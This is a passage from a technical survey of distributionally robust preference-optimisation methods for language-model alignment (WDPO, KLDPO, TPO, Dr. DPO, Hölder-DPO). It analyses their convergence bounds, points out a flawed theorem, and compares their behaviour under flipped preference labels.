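Here K = log(1 + exp(4βB)) is the largest loss the policy can have on any pair, and γ = β²σ(4βB)σ(−4βB) is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. The left-hand side is a squared distance, so the distance itself shrinks as n^(−1/4). Xu and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and four times as much for DPO.

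The slower rate comes from the proof method. The proof first uses the duality formula and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent terms deviates from its expected value, to show that the worst-case loss on the sample is within order 1/√n of its true value. Convexity then implies that a policy at distance D from the optimum has an excess loss of at least γcD²/2. Together, these bounds limit D² to order 1/√n, and therefore D to order n^(−1/4).

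The DPO proof compares gradients instead. At the true optimum, the sample gradient is just sampling noise of order 1/√n, while the curvature produces an opposing gradient proportional to D, so D is also of order 1/√n. Xu and colleagues explain that they could not use this argument for WDPO because the worst-case loss has no convenient formula for its gradient, and they leave a better rate as an open question.

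The proof for WDPO also has a gap. Xu and colleagues state their concentration lemma for a policy fixed in advance but apply it to the fitted policy, which depends on the sample. They also extend the bound from one value of the adversary's multiplier to all values at once on the grounds that K is the same for each, but a shared K is not sufficient for this. The usual repair is to prove the bound for all policies simultaneously. This typically adds a term that grows with √d, but it keeps the n^(−1/4) rate when the number of features is fixed.

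KLDPO has the same rate, with K replaced by

T_max × exp(L / (2T_min)),

where L is the largest possible loss, and T_min and T_max are limits on the temperature λ in the dual formula. The theorem describes these limits as universal constants, but in the proof T_min depends on the problem. The appendix also adds an assumption that the same T_max works for every policy. This assumption is unnecessary when the loss is bounded, because the dual formula never selects a temperature above L/ρ.

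The n^(−1/4) rate is probably a limitation of the proofs. KLDPO's algorithm fixes the temperature at τ, and minimising τ log[mean of exp(ℓ/τ)] is equivalent to minimising the mean of exp(ℓ/τ). This mean is an average over independent pairs, so the gradient argument applies and gives n^(−1/2) when the algorithm uses the whole dataset. The same holds for WDPO where its worst-case loss reduces to DPO's loss plus ρ‖w‖, because the penalty does not depend on the sample.

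Sahu and Wells's *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) studies the related loss used in REBEL, which fits differences in reward by regression. It recovers the slow rate of earlier analyses, √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and then improves it to d/n for both Wasserstein and KL balls. In terms of distance, the rate improves from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2). Sahu and Wells conclude that robustness does not worsen the statistical rate in their setting. Their theorem does not cover the logistic loss in WDPO and KLDPO, but it makes a faster rate for them more plausible.

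### The WDPO bound in numbers

Take β = 0.1, B = 1, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then K is 0.913 and γ is 0.0024, and the theorem gives

‖θₙ − θ^W‖² ≤ 20,600 / √n.

Any two permitted parameter vectors are within 2B = 2 of each other, so the bound is informative only when its right-hand side is below 4, which requires about 27 million pairs. For the roughly 170,000 dialogues in Anthropic's HH dataset, the theorem limits the distance to 7.1, more than three times the trivial bound of 2.

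Reducing the error bound to 0.1 would take 4.3 trillion pairs. With the same numbers and ten features, Xu and colleagues' result for plain DPO beats the trivial bound at about 0.9 million pairs and reaches 0.1 at about 360 million. (Their DPO bound contains a free constant that has to shrink as n grows, and these figures set it to zero.)

The example uses favourable values of c and B. Coverage of c = 0.1 is possible only with 40 features or fewer. With 1,000 features, c is at most 0.004, and the number of pairs rises from 27 million to at least 17 billion. Setting B = 1 limits every margin to 0.4, so the policy can never give a label a probability above 60%. The table shows the effect of raising B.

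| B | Largest possible margin | Highest probability of a label | Pairs needed to beat the trivial bound 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 27 million |
| 10 | 4 | 98% | 9.5 million |
| 25 | 10 | 99.995% | 230 billion |

The required number of pairs first falls because the trivial bound becomes weaker, then rises steeply because the loss is almost flat at large margins. A smaller β also increases it, since γ is roughly proportional to β². At β = 0.01, which Xu and colleagues use for their Llama models, B = 1 requires 150 billion pairs.

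KLDPO's bound is worse at low temperatures because the number of pairs it requires is proportional to exp(L/T_min). For L = 0.913, this factor is about 9,200 when T_min is 0.1 and about 10^79 when it is 0.005. Xu and colleagues used both temperatures in their experiments.

These sample sizes are sufficient, so a policy may converge with far less data, but they are too large for the theorems to explain the results of experiments with thousands of pairs. The theorems also describe exact solutions for a fixed radius, whereas WDPO's code uses a gradient penalty and KLDPO's code fixes the temperature.

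### TPO's bound and the smallest group

TPO divides the data into m groups and lets the adversary change their proportions. Jian and Yang's bound is

‖θₙ − θ*‖² ≤ (4 / (γc)) × max over groups of [2A√(d/n_g) + K_g√(log(2m/δ) / (2n_g))],

where θ* minimises the true robust loss, n_g is the number of pairs in group g, and K_g is the largest possible loss in that group. A is proportional to K_g, with an unspecified numerical constant and a logarithmic factor. The assumptions resemble Xu and colleagues', but coverage has to hold after the adversary has perturbed the prompt embeddings.

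With a single group and a label radius of zero, the second term equals the WDPO bound. The first term comes from proving the result for all policies at once, a step missing from the WDPO proof. It can be the larger of the two. In the numerical example, with ten features and the unspecified constant set to 1, it raises the number of pairs required from 27 million to about 1 billion.

The smallest group determines the rate because its average loss is the least certain. If a dataset of 100,000 pairs includes a group of 1,000, the bound is no better than if every group had 1,000 pairs. This can be too pessimistic, because TPO's group radius limits how much weight the adversary can move. With a radius of 0.1, a group with 1% of the data can receive at most 11% of the weight. The bound still takes the maximum over groups, even when the group radius is zero and the proportions cannot change.

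Jian and Yang also hold the penalty for perturbing prompts fixed, as their algorithm does. The theorem therefore describes convergence for a chosen penalty, and the radius implied by that penalty can vary with the policy.

### What the estimates converge to

Both θ^W and its KLDPO counterpart are robust solutions for the distribution that produced the training data, including any flipped labels. So if labels are corrupted, more data brings the estimate closer to the robust solution for the corrupted distribution.

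In the repeated comparison with a true preference of 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, the clean margin is 2.20, but KLDPO with τ = 1 converges to 0.52. A million labels would be enough to estimate that limit to within about 0.002, but the limit is 1.68 below the clean margin.

In Xu and colleagues' formal model, annotators choose according to the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, so no labels are flipped. But the WDPO proof uses only independence, bounded losses and coverage, so it would also hold for labels that were random or reversed throughout. For the same reason, it cannot imply that the policy recovers the true preferences. The rDPO bound does concern the clean solution, because the rDPO loss uses a known flip rate to correct for the noise.

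Robust solutions differ from the DPO solution even on clean data. In the same example without flips, KLDPO's margin would be 1.10. The difference vanishes if the radius shrinks as the dataset grows, as it does in the approximation behind WDPO, where the radius is of order 1/√n. The KLDPO and WDPO solutions then approach the DPO solution for the nominal distribution, which is still wrong if the labels are corrupted.

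### When the ball reaches the clean data

DRO's other guarantee, which does not depend on convergence, is that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the clean loss whenever the ball contains the clean distribution. But a ball large enough to contain it may prevent the policy from learning anything.

Suppose that every faithful label for a comparison favours answer 1, and that annotators flip a share ε of the labels. A KL ball cannot relabel pairs, but it can contain the distribution that drops the wrong ones. Keeping only the correct pairs multiplies their weight by 1/(1 − ε), so the divergence is

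log(1/(1 − ε)) = −log(1 − ε).

A ball of this radius also contains distributions with more wrong labels than the data. The one in which exactly half are wrong has a divergence of

½ log(½ / (1 − ε)) + ½ log(½ / ε) = −½ log(4ε(1 − ε)).

It lies inside the ball if this divergence is at most −log(1 − ε). Multiplying both sides by −2 and exponentiating gives 4ε(1 − ε) ≥ (1 − ε)², which simplifies to ε ≥ 1/5. At a flip rate of 20%, both divergences are 0.223.

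When half of the labels are wrong, a margin of M has an average loss of ½φ(M) + ½φ(−M), which is above log 2 unless M is zero. A margin of zero has a loss of log 2 under every distribution, so it has the lowest worst-case loss once the ball includes the half-wrong distribution. The table shows the results when the radius is just large enough for the ball to include the clean data distribution.

| Flip rate ε | Radius needed | Lowest share of correct labels in the ball | DPO's ideal margin | Worst-case ideal margin |
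|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 87% | 2.94 | 1.87 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 74% | 2.20 | 1.04 |
| 15% | 0.163 | 62% | 1.73 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 50% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.357 | 29% | 0.85 | 0 |

The ideal margin on clean labels is unlimited here, so plain DPO is closer to it in every row. At flip rates of 20% and above, the guarantee holds but is useless, because the robust policy gives each answer the same probability as the reference does. The same result holds for a whole dataset of such comparisons if the flip rate is uniform, because the adversary can make half of the labels wrong on every comparison.

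This threshold is not visible when KLDPO's temperature τ is fixed, because KLDPO's ideal margin is τ/(τ + 1) times DPO's and so reaches zero only when τ does. The 10% row corresponds to τ = 0.90 and the 15% row to τ = 0.37.

The threshold is slightly higher for less clear-cut comparisons. With a true preference of p = 0.9, a ball just large enough to reach the clean label distribution also contains an even split once the flip rate reaches 23%. The threshold approaches 25% as comparisons get closer to a tie.

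For a Wasserstein ball it is 25% at every p. Flips move the recorded share of labels for answer 1 from p to a value ε(2p − 1) closer to one half. A ball that can undo this shift can also move the share equally far in the other direction, to

½ + (1 − 4ε)(p − ½).

This equals one half at ε = ¼. The calculation assumes the adversary changes only labels, but letting it also change the text could not make a non-zero margin optimal above the threshold.

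These thresholds give one measure of the "excessive conservatism" that the workshop paper *DPO-PRO* criticises in earlier methods. DPO-PRO has the same 25% limit, because its chi-squared ball also moves a soft score equally far in both directions. TPO's label ball does worse when each comparison has a single label. It needs a radius of 1 to contain the correct version of a flipped label, but the ideal margin is already zero at a radius of one half.

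By contrast, in the example where all faithful labels favour answer 1, a favourable-case loss over the KL ball is lowest when the distribution keeps only the correct pairs and the margin is large and positive. This holds for any radius between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε, the radius at which the ball also includes the distribution containing only wrong labels. The range is 0.22 to 1.61 at a flip rate of 20% and narrows to 0.51 to 0.92 at 40%. Training could still settle on a negative margin if it started from one.

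### A check of Dr. DPO's theorem

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 appears to supply what the estimation results lack. It considers any distribution Q within KL radius η' of the data distribution P, and states that with probability at least 1 − δ

loss under Q ≤ Dr. DPO loss on N samples + slack,

where the slack vanishes as N grows. Wu and colleagues interpret Q as an ideal distribution that ranks every pair correctly. If the theorem held, a low Dr. DPO loss would therefore imply a low loss on clean data.

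The theorem's inequality is in the wrong direction, as the case where Q equals P shows. P is in the ball at any radius, so the theorem implies that, with enough data, the average DPO loss is no greater than the Dr. DPO loss. But a favourable-case loss with a fixed temperature is below the average unless all the pair losses are equal. For the three example pairs, the DPO loss is 0.58 and the Dr. DPO loss at β' = 1 is 0.47.

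The error is in equation 34 of the appendix. With h = −ℓ for the log-likelihood of a label, the argument runs

loss under Q = E_Q[h] ≤ max E[h] = β' log E_P[exp(h/β')] = Dr. DPO loss,

where the maximum is over the ball. Three of these steps fail:

- The first equality treats the log-likelihood h as a loss, although the loss is −h.
- The inequality is correct, but the equality after it leaves out the radius term β'η'. Wu and colleagues keep the corresponding term in equation 25, their derivation for plain DPO.
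- The last equality has the wrong sign, because their own definition of the Dr. DPO loss is −β' log E_P[exp(h/β')].

A correct version takes only a few lines. Let T be the distribution that multiplies each pair's weight in P by exp(h/β') / E_P[exp(h/β')], as Dr. DPO does. A KL divergence is never negative, so

0 ≤ KL(Q‖T) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[h]/β' + log E_P[exp(h/β')].

Multiplying by β' and using KL(Q‖P) ≤ η' gives

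E_Q[h] ≤ β'η' + β' log E_P[exp(h/β')].

Replacing h with −ℓ and reversing the signs turns this into

E_Q[ℓ] ≥ Dr. DPO loss − β'η'.

The argument therefore gives a lower bound on the loss under Q. With a Dr. DPO loss of 0.47, β' = 1 and a radius of 0.223, the loss on the ideal distribution is at least 0.25, but the result does not rule out a much higher loss. For example, the distribution that puts half of the weight on pair C is within a radius of 0.06 and has a loss of 0.77.

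Reading the left-hand side literally as E_Q[h] would make the theorem trivial. A log-likelihood is never positive and the Dr. DPO loss is never negative, so the inequality would hold, apart from the slack, for any policy and any Q.

The slack can also have the wrong sign. It is a margin of error, so it should not be negative. But the theorem assumes that h lies between a and b, and the slack is proportional to b, which cannot be positive. For margins from −5 to 5, with β' = 1, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the published formula gives a slack of −0.024.

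The formula also measures the wrong quantity. McDiarmid's inequality, which the proof uses, requires a limit on how much the whole sample loss can change when one pair is replaced. Wu and colleagues instead limit the change in one weighted term. The correct limit is

β' log(1 + (exp((b − a)/β') − 1)/N),

which leads to a slack of 1.79 in the example and 0.18 with a million pairs. This slack grows rapidly as β' falls, so Wu and colleagues' advice to use more data with a smaller β' still makes sense.

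Wu and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2025, and there appears to be no published correction of the theorem or reply to it. Xu and colleagues say the paper provides no theoretical guarantees, but they do not discuss Theorem 4.2. The error does not affect Dr. DPO's gradient or experimental results, which do not depend on the theorem.

A weaker guarantee holds at β' = 1, where the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the policy gives the recorded labels. Correcting a share ε of the labels changes this average by at most ε, because each probability is between 0 and 1. For example, if the policy gives the recorded labels an average probability of 70% and a fifth of them are wrong, it gives the correct labels an average of at least 50% on the same pairs. This bound holds even if an adversary chose which labels to flip.

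## What robust statistics says about training on bad data

A worst-case loss protects a policy against changes in the data distribution after training. Wrong labels are already in the training data, and statisticians have studied that problem separately since about 1960, under the name of robust statistics. They usually give less weight to points that fit badly, whereas a worst-case loss gives those points more weight.

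### Errors before training and shifts after it

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference to the order of events. If the distribution shifts after training, the learner must choose a policy before seeing the new distribution. The cautious choice minimises the largest loss over everything that might follow:

min over policies of [max over Q of E_Q[loss]].

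If contamination comes first, the learner can inspect the damaged data and try to undo the damage. Blanchet and colleagues replace the ambiguity set with a "rectification set", which contains the distributions that the data might have had before contamination. The learner then picks the policy and the distribution together:

min over policies of [min over Q of E_Q[loss]].

These are the worst-case and favourable-case losses, so Dr. DPO belongs to robust statistics despite its name.

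The second formula depends on the extra assumption that a good policy fits the clean data better than it fits the errors. If it fits the errors better, the inner minimum moves the data further from the truth.

### How outliers destabilise worst-case training

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested two worst-case losses on classification tasks. CVaR averages the loss over the fraction α of the data with the highest loss, and the other uses a chi-squared ball. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, both gave lower accuracy than ordinary training. Their test accuracy also fluctuated between epochs while the training loss fell steadily.

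To test whether outliers were responsible, the researchers removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss under an ordinary model and retrained, doing this five times in total. After they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples, both worst-case losses became accurate and stable. This test alone is weak, because it may also have removed examples that were difficult but correct. The researchers then flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both worst-case losses became much less accurate and stable.

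Their remedy, DORO, sorts the examples in each batch by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies the worst-case loss to the rest. With 64 examples in a batch and ε = 0.1, it discards six. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the worst-performing demographic or other subgroup.

| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
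| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved every figure, though several of the confidence intervals overlap. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-squared. Zhai and colleagues chose the best model with a validation set that recorded each example's subgroup, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in practice.

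They also prove that the clean loss on the worst subgroup is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where α is the smallest subgroup's share of the data and σ bounds the root-mean-square loss. This is a weak guarantee for preference data. With α = ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.69, the expression is 6.9, ten times the DPO loss of an untrained policy.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO on other grounds. The algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Its error rates are also worse than those of established robust methods under comparable assumptions. For squared loss, those methods achieve a parameter error of order ε^(3/4), while DORO's excess-loss bound of order ε^(1/2) corresponds to a larger parameter error, of order ε^(1/4).

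One could discard the preference pairs with the highest losses and apply KLDPO to the rest. This works if wrongly labelled pairs have higher losses than correctly labelled pairs on requests the policy has yet to learn. If both kinds of pair have a margin of −2, sorting by loss cannot separate them. At the start of DPO training every pair has a loss of 0.69, so the first discards would be arbitrary.

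### A Wasserstein ball that allows for both

In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) assume a small shift everywhere in the data plus arbitrary corruption of a share ε. An ordinary Wasserstein ball handles this corruption badly because a few distant outliers can make the Wasserstein distance enormous. Nietert and colleagues show that in simple regression problems such corruption can drive the excess risk of ordinary Wasserstein DRO to infinity.

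Their modified distance leaves out the share ε of the mass that contributes most to the Wasserstein distance and measures the distance for the rest. This solves a problem with WDPO's ball for preference data, where flipped labels keep the clean data at a distance from the corrupted data that does not shrink as the dataset grows. Flipping up to a share ε of the labels adds nothing to the modified distance, so the ball's radius only has to cover small shifts and sampling error.

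The learner still minimises the worst case over the ball, but only over distributions that satisfy a condition on the spread of clean data, such as bounded covariance. This condition rules out extreme outliers. For a loss with slope at most L in d dimensions, the excess risk is then at most of order

L(ρ + √(dε)).

With lighter tails, the corruption term falls to ε√(d + log(1/ε)). For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is a drop from 3.2 to 1.0, ignoring constants. The dependence on d weakens further if the loss depends on only a few linear features of the data, as it does for a log-linear policy.

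A flipped label is not extreme in this sense, however, because it leaves the answers and the spread of the features unchanged. Suppose ρ is zero and every faithful label for a comparison favours answer 1. The recorded share for answer 1 is then 1 − ε, and the adversary can lower it by another ε to 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 10%, the ideal margin is 1.39, compared with 2.20 for DPO. The margin reaches zero at a flip rate of 25%, as it did for the earlier Wasserstein ball. The method therefore helps against extreme data points, but it is still too pessimistic for ordinary label flips.

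### When the worst case returns the ordinary classifier

Worst-case training has another weakness in classification, even on clean data. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves three results about balls based on KL and similar divergences.

An adversary that can only reweight the data raises the error rate by putting more weight on the examples the classifier gets wrong. For a KL ball of a given radius, the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. With a radius of 0.06, an ordinary error rate of 10% can rise to 22%, and one of 20% can rise to 35%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, unless the ball is so large that the worst case reaches 100%.

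With training losses such as the logistic loss, worst-case training makes the same decisions as ordinary training if the model can represent any function and the data are unlimited. For example, KLDPO's ideal margins are smaller than DPO's but always have the same sign.

Hu and colleagues show that, for models of limited flexibility, including neural networks, any solution of worst-case training is a stationary point of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss. A steeper loss multiplies the original gradient by a factor that never falls as the loss rises. The exponential loss, which KLDPO uses in effect at τ = 1, is steeper than the logistic loss. Worst-case training may lead such a model to different decisions than ordinary training would, but they conclude that in classification the harm from greater sensitivity to outliers outweighs the method's benefits.

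This conclusion applies most directly to preference accuracy, the share of pairs a policy ranks correctly. When a language model generates text, the size of the margin matters as well as its sign, so KLDPO could change the answers users receive without improving the rankings. Hu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the shifts the adversary may use. TPO's separate radius for user groups is one such restriction.

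### The influence of an implausible label

In robust statistics, the influence function measures how fast the fitted parameters change as one adds a small amount of bad data. For these losses it is proportional to the gradient from the bad pair, so the gradient formulas in the section on KL balls also show how the influence varies. The table shows each loss's pull on a pair relative to its pull at a margin of zero.

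| Loss | M = 0 | M = −2 | M = −5 | M = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.0007 | below 0.0000001 |

Statisticians call a loss "redescending" if the influence of a point returns to zero as the point becomes more extreme, as it does in the last two rows.

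The last row comes from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, who designed Hölder-DPO to have this property. With s = σ(M), their training loss is

−(1 + γ) × mean of s^γ + γ × mean of s^(1+γ).

The derivative of the Hölder-DPO loss with respect to the reward margin is proportional to s^γ(1 − s)², where s is the sigmoid of the margin, so it vanishes as s approaches 0 or 1. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO is redescending and that DPO, cDPO and rDPO are not.

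Fujisawa and colleagues also list Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO as not redescending, which conflicts with its gradient. Dr. DPO multiplies DPO's gradient by σ(M)^(1/β'), divided by an average over the data. Fujisawa and colleagues' proof for Hölder-DPO relies on σ(M)^γ, which is the same factor when γ = 1/β'. The conflict probably arises because their general formula evaluates each loss on the flipped pairs alone. Dr. DPO reduces to plain DPO on a single pair, but it normalises over the whole dataset, where the factor does go to zero.

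### What Hölder-DPO finds

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the loss on film reviews with 10,000 training pairs and flip rates from 10% to 40%. Hölder-DPO earned more reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO throughout. With 40% of labels flipped in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the preferred answer in the dataset:

| Model | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Hölder-DPO |
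|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 58.0% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 63.1% |
| NeMo-12B | 60.2% | 59.9% | 62.0% | 64.7% |

Both redescending losses beat both of the others.

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels and flags the least plausible pairs. With 40% of labels flipped in the film-review test, the default γ = 2 gave an estimate of 24%, and 93% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% but lowered the precision to 83%. Developers who do not know the flip rate cannot tell which γ gives the more accurate estimate.

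On the original Anthropic HH data, without artificial flips, the estimate was about 25%. Removing the flagged pairs improved every method tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. Many of the removed pairs involved harmful requests where both answers supplied the information, so neither was a good choice.

The 25% is probably not a rate of labelling errors. The estimator simplifies to

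1 − (mean of s) × (mean of s^γ) / (mean of s^(1+γ)).

If the policy is certain about every comparison and contradicts a quarter of the labels, this figure equals 25%, whatever the reason. Annotators who honestly split 75 to 25 on every comparison would produce the same figure even with no flipped labels. Fujisawa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the clean policy gives flipped labels almost no probability. The film-review test suits that assumption because they had removed pairs with similar rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the less popular label on a close comparison can have a probability of 40%.

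### Why uniform flips leave Dr. DPO's optimum unchanged

Vanishing influence explains why one absurd label does little damage. A stronger argument covers any number of flips below one half. At β' = 1, with the weights computed over the whole dataset, Dr. DPO maximises the mean of σ(M). Suppose each label flips with probability ε. A comparison whose faithful label has margin M then contributes, on average,

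(1 − ε)σ(M) + εσ(−M).

Since σ(M) + σ(−M) = 1, this equals

(1 − 2ε)σ(M) + ε.

Noise therefore multiplies every policy's score by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the policy that was best on clean labels is still best. This result holds for any class of policies, including neural networks, without an estimate of ε.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, prove the general result that a loss tolerates uniform flips if its values for the two labels always add to the same constant. The sigmoid loss σ(−M), which is one minus Dr. DPO's score, meets this condition. Hölder-DPO's loss also meets it at the default γ = 2, because 3s² − 2s³ and the same expression with 1 − s in place of s add to one. Fujisawa and colleagues do not mention this property, but it may account for part of their results.

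DPO's loss does not meet the condition, because φ(M) + φ(−M) rises from 1.39 at a margin of zero to 2.25 at a margin of 2. Label noise therefore penalises large margins. This only shrinks the margins if the policy can set each one separately, but it can change the ranking when comparisons share parameters, as Manwani and Sastry (2011) found for most standard losses in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*.

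For example, suppose policy A ranks every comparison correctly, but its margins are ten times as large on half of the comparisons as on the other half. Policy B has margins of equal size everywhere but ranks 5% of comparisons wrongly. Training can multiply all of a policy's margins by any positive number. The table gives the best score each policy can reach or approach.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
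|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss, clean labels | 0 | 0.20 | A |
| DPO loss, 20% flipped | 0.58 | 0.54 | B |
| Mean of σ(M), clean labels | 1 | 0.95 | A |
| Mean of σ(M), 20% flipped | 0.80 | 0.77 | A |

With noisy labels, DPO has to limit policy A's large margins, which leaves the other half of its margins close to zero. DPO therefore selects the policy that makes mistakes, while Dr. DPO still selects A.

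The noise makes the right choice harder to detect because it shrinks the differences between policies by a factor of 1 − 2ε. This requires roughly as much extra data as rDPO does, and rDPO also requires the value of ε.

### Where the argument stops

Like rDPO's correction, the equality holds only on average and does not cover a network that has memorised the recorded labels. Ghosh and colleagues prove their theorem for unlimited data and argue only that it is plausible for finite samples. The sigmoid loss is also non-convex, so training may not reach the best policy.

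Non-uniform flips change the result because they reweight the comparisons. If the flip rate is ε(x), the score becomes the mean of (1 − 2ε(x))σ(M) plus a constant. A comparison with a 1% flip rate gets a weight of 0.98, one with 40% gets 0.2, and one with 60% gets −0.2. When the weight is negative, the score rises if the policy ranks the comparison wrongly.

Ghosh and colleagues show that if every flip rate is below one half, a policy with zero loss on clean labels remains optimal when the labels are noisy. If no policy achieves zero clean loss, training must trade some comparisons off against others. The clean loss of the policy learnt from noisy data is then at most the best clean loss divided by 1 − 2ε_max, where ε_max is the highest flip rate. For example, if the highest flip rate is 40% and the best clean loss is 0.05, the bound is 0.25.

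Small batches break the symmetry because Dr. DPO takes the logarithm of each batch's average. Minimising the mean of σ(−M) without the logarithm would have the same optimum over the full dataset and would work at any batch size. The problem may also have affected Fujisawa and colleagues' comparison of methods on a curated version of the HH data, where they used batches of four pairs and accumulated gradients over eight batches. If their Dr. DPO code averages within each batch of four, 40% of labels are flipped, and all margins are 2 or −2, a flipped pair gets 22% of a correct pair's weight on average, compared with 14% when the weights cover the whole dataset.

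The most serious limit is honest disagreement among annotators. If 60% of them sincerely prefer answer 1, DPO would stop raising the margin at 0.41, but Dr. DPO at β' = 1 keeps raising it until training ends. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.41 multiplies the reference model's odds of generating answer 1 over answer 2 by 58, while a margin of 2 multiplies them by 485 million.

One cannot tell from the labels alone whether a 60/40 split comes from disagreement or from flipped labels. Ghosh and colleagues point out that one can always regard overlapping classes as cleanly separated classes with non-uniform noise. For preferences, this means counting every minority vote as an error. That does no harm if a developer only wants to know which answer most people prefer, but a policy trained this way almost never gives the answer that the other 40% wanted. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that Hölder-DPO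 relies on the same assumption. Where minority opinions matter, they recommend distributionally robust methods that account for under-represented groups.

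## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

The usual test of a robust loss is to flip a random share of the training labels. In theory, at flip rates below one half, Dr. DPO should still learn the majority preference, while KLDPO should give most of its weight to wrong labels. Most of the published experiments cover Dr. DPO, and very few test KLDPO or WDPO.

### Dr. DPO on Anthropic's dialogues

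In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues for one epoch, then trained it for another epoch with each loss, at β = 0.1. For Dr. DPO they set β' to 1. The table shows preference accuracy on the test pairs, in per cent.

| Flip rate | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Dr. DPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 | 2.59 |
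| 10% | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 | 3.11 |
| 20% | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 | 2.91 |
| 30% | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 | 4.11 |
| 40% | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 | 3.60 |

The researchers also tested cDPO and IPO, a 2023 variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, giving every margin a finite target. cDPO scored almost the same as DPO, with 63.48% on the original labels and 55.31% at a flip rate of 40%. IPO does not model noise, but it beat DPO by roughly two points on average, a larger gain than that of rDPO, which corrects for this kind of noise.

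Dr. DPO is the most accurate at every flip rate, but most of its lead is already present at 0% flips. Between 0% and 40% flips, its accuracy falls by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. These drops may understate the difference between the methods, because guessing would score 50%. Dr. DPO keeps 54% of its original advantage over guessing, compared with 49% for rDPO and 38% for DPO, so it seems to tolerate the added flips somewhat better.

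Dr. DPO pulls ahead early in training, as it should if it learns the general pattern before it can memorise the exceptions.

When Wu and colleagues varied β', the best value fell as the noise increased. Developers who do not know the flip rate therefore cannot pick the best value, so results at a fixed β' are more useful. With β' fixed at 1, Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every β tested.

A further test used film reviews from IMDB, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, DPO moved away from the reference model more slowly over one epoch and achieved a lower reward. Dr. DPO achieved a higher reward than DPO both with the original labels and with 40% flipped.

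Wu and colleagues also corrupted the text of HH dialogues instead of the labels, by masking or replacing 5% to 15% of the tokens. Dr. DPO was between 0.4 and 1.8 points more accurate than DPO. For both kinds of corruption, the gap was largest at 10% and slightly smaller at 15%, although they write that Dr. DPO's advantage grows with more noise.

### A win rate that rises with the noise

Accuracy measures how a policy ranks answers that other models wrote, so Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the policy's own answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. They report a second evaluation at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

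| Loss | Original labels | 40% flipped | Original labels, temperature 0.7 | 40% flipped, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.36 | 49.00 | 48.30 | 48.49 |
| cDPO | 51.46 | 45.68 | 47.96 | 46.14 |
| Dr. DPO | 56.67 | 61.65 | 53.62 | 56.71 |

Dr. DPO's win rate rises by five points when 40% of the labels are flipped, but its accuracy falls by more than seven. The flips remove information about what people prefer, so they can't have helped the policy learn those preferences.

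Part of the rise may be chance. The results have no error bars, and with 500 test prompts, for example, the difference between two win rates would have a standard error of about three points. But other losses also improved. rDPO rose from 52.15% to 53.54% in the first evaluation, and at a temperature of 0.7, IPO rose from 51.20% to 52.39% and even DPO rose slightly. GPT-4's judgements may depend on qualities that the HH labels track poorly. If so, fitting those labels too closely can lower a policy's win rate, and noise that limits the fit would help.

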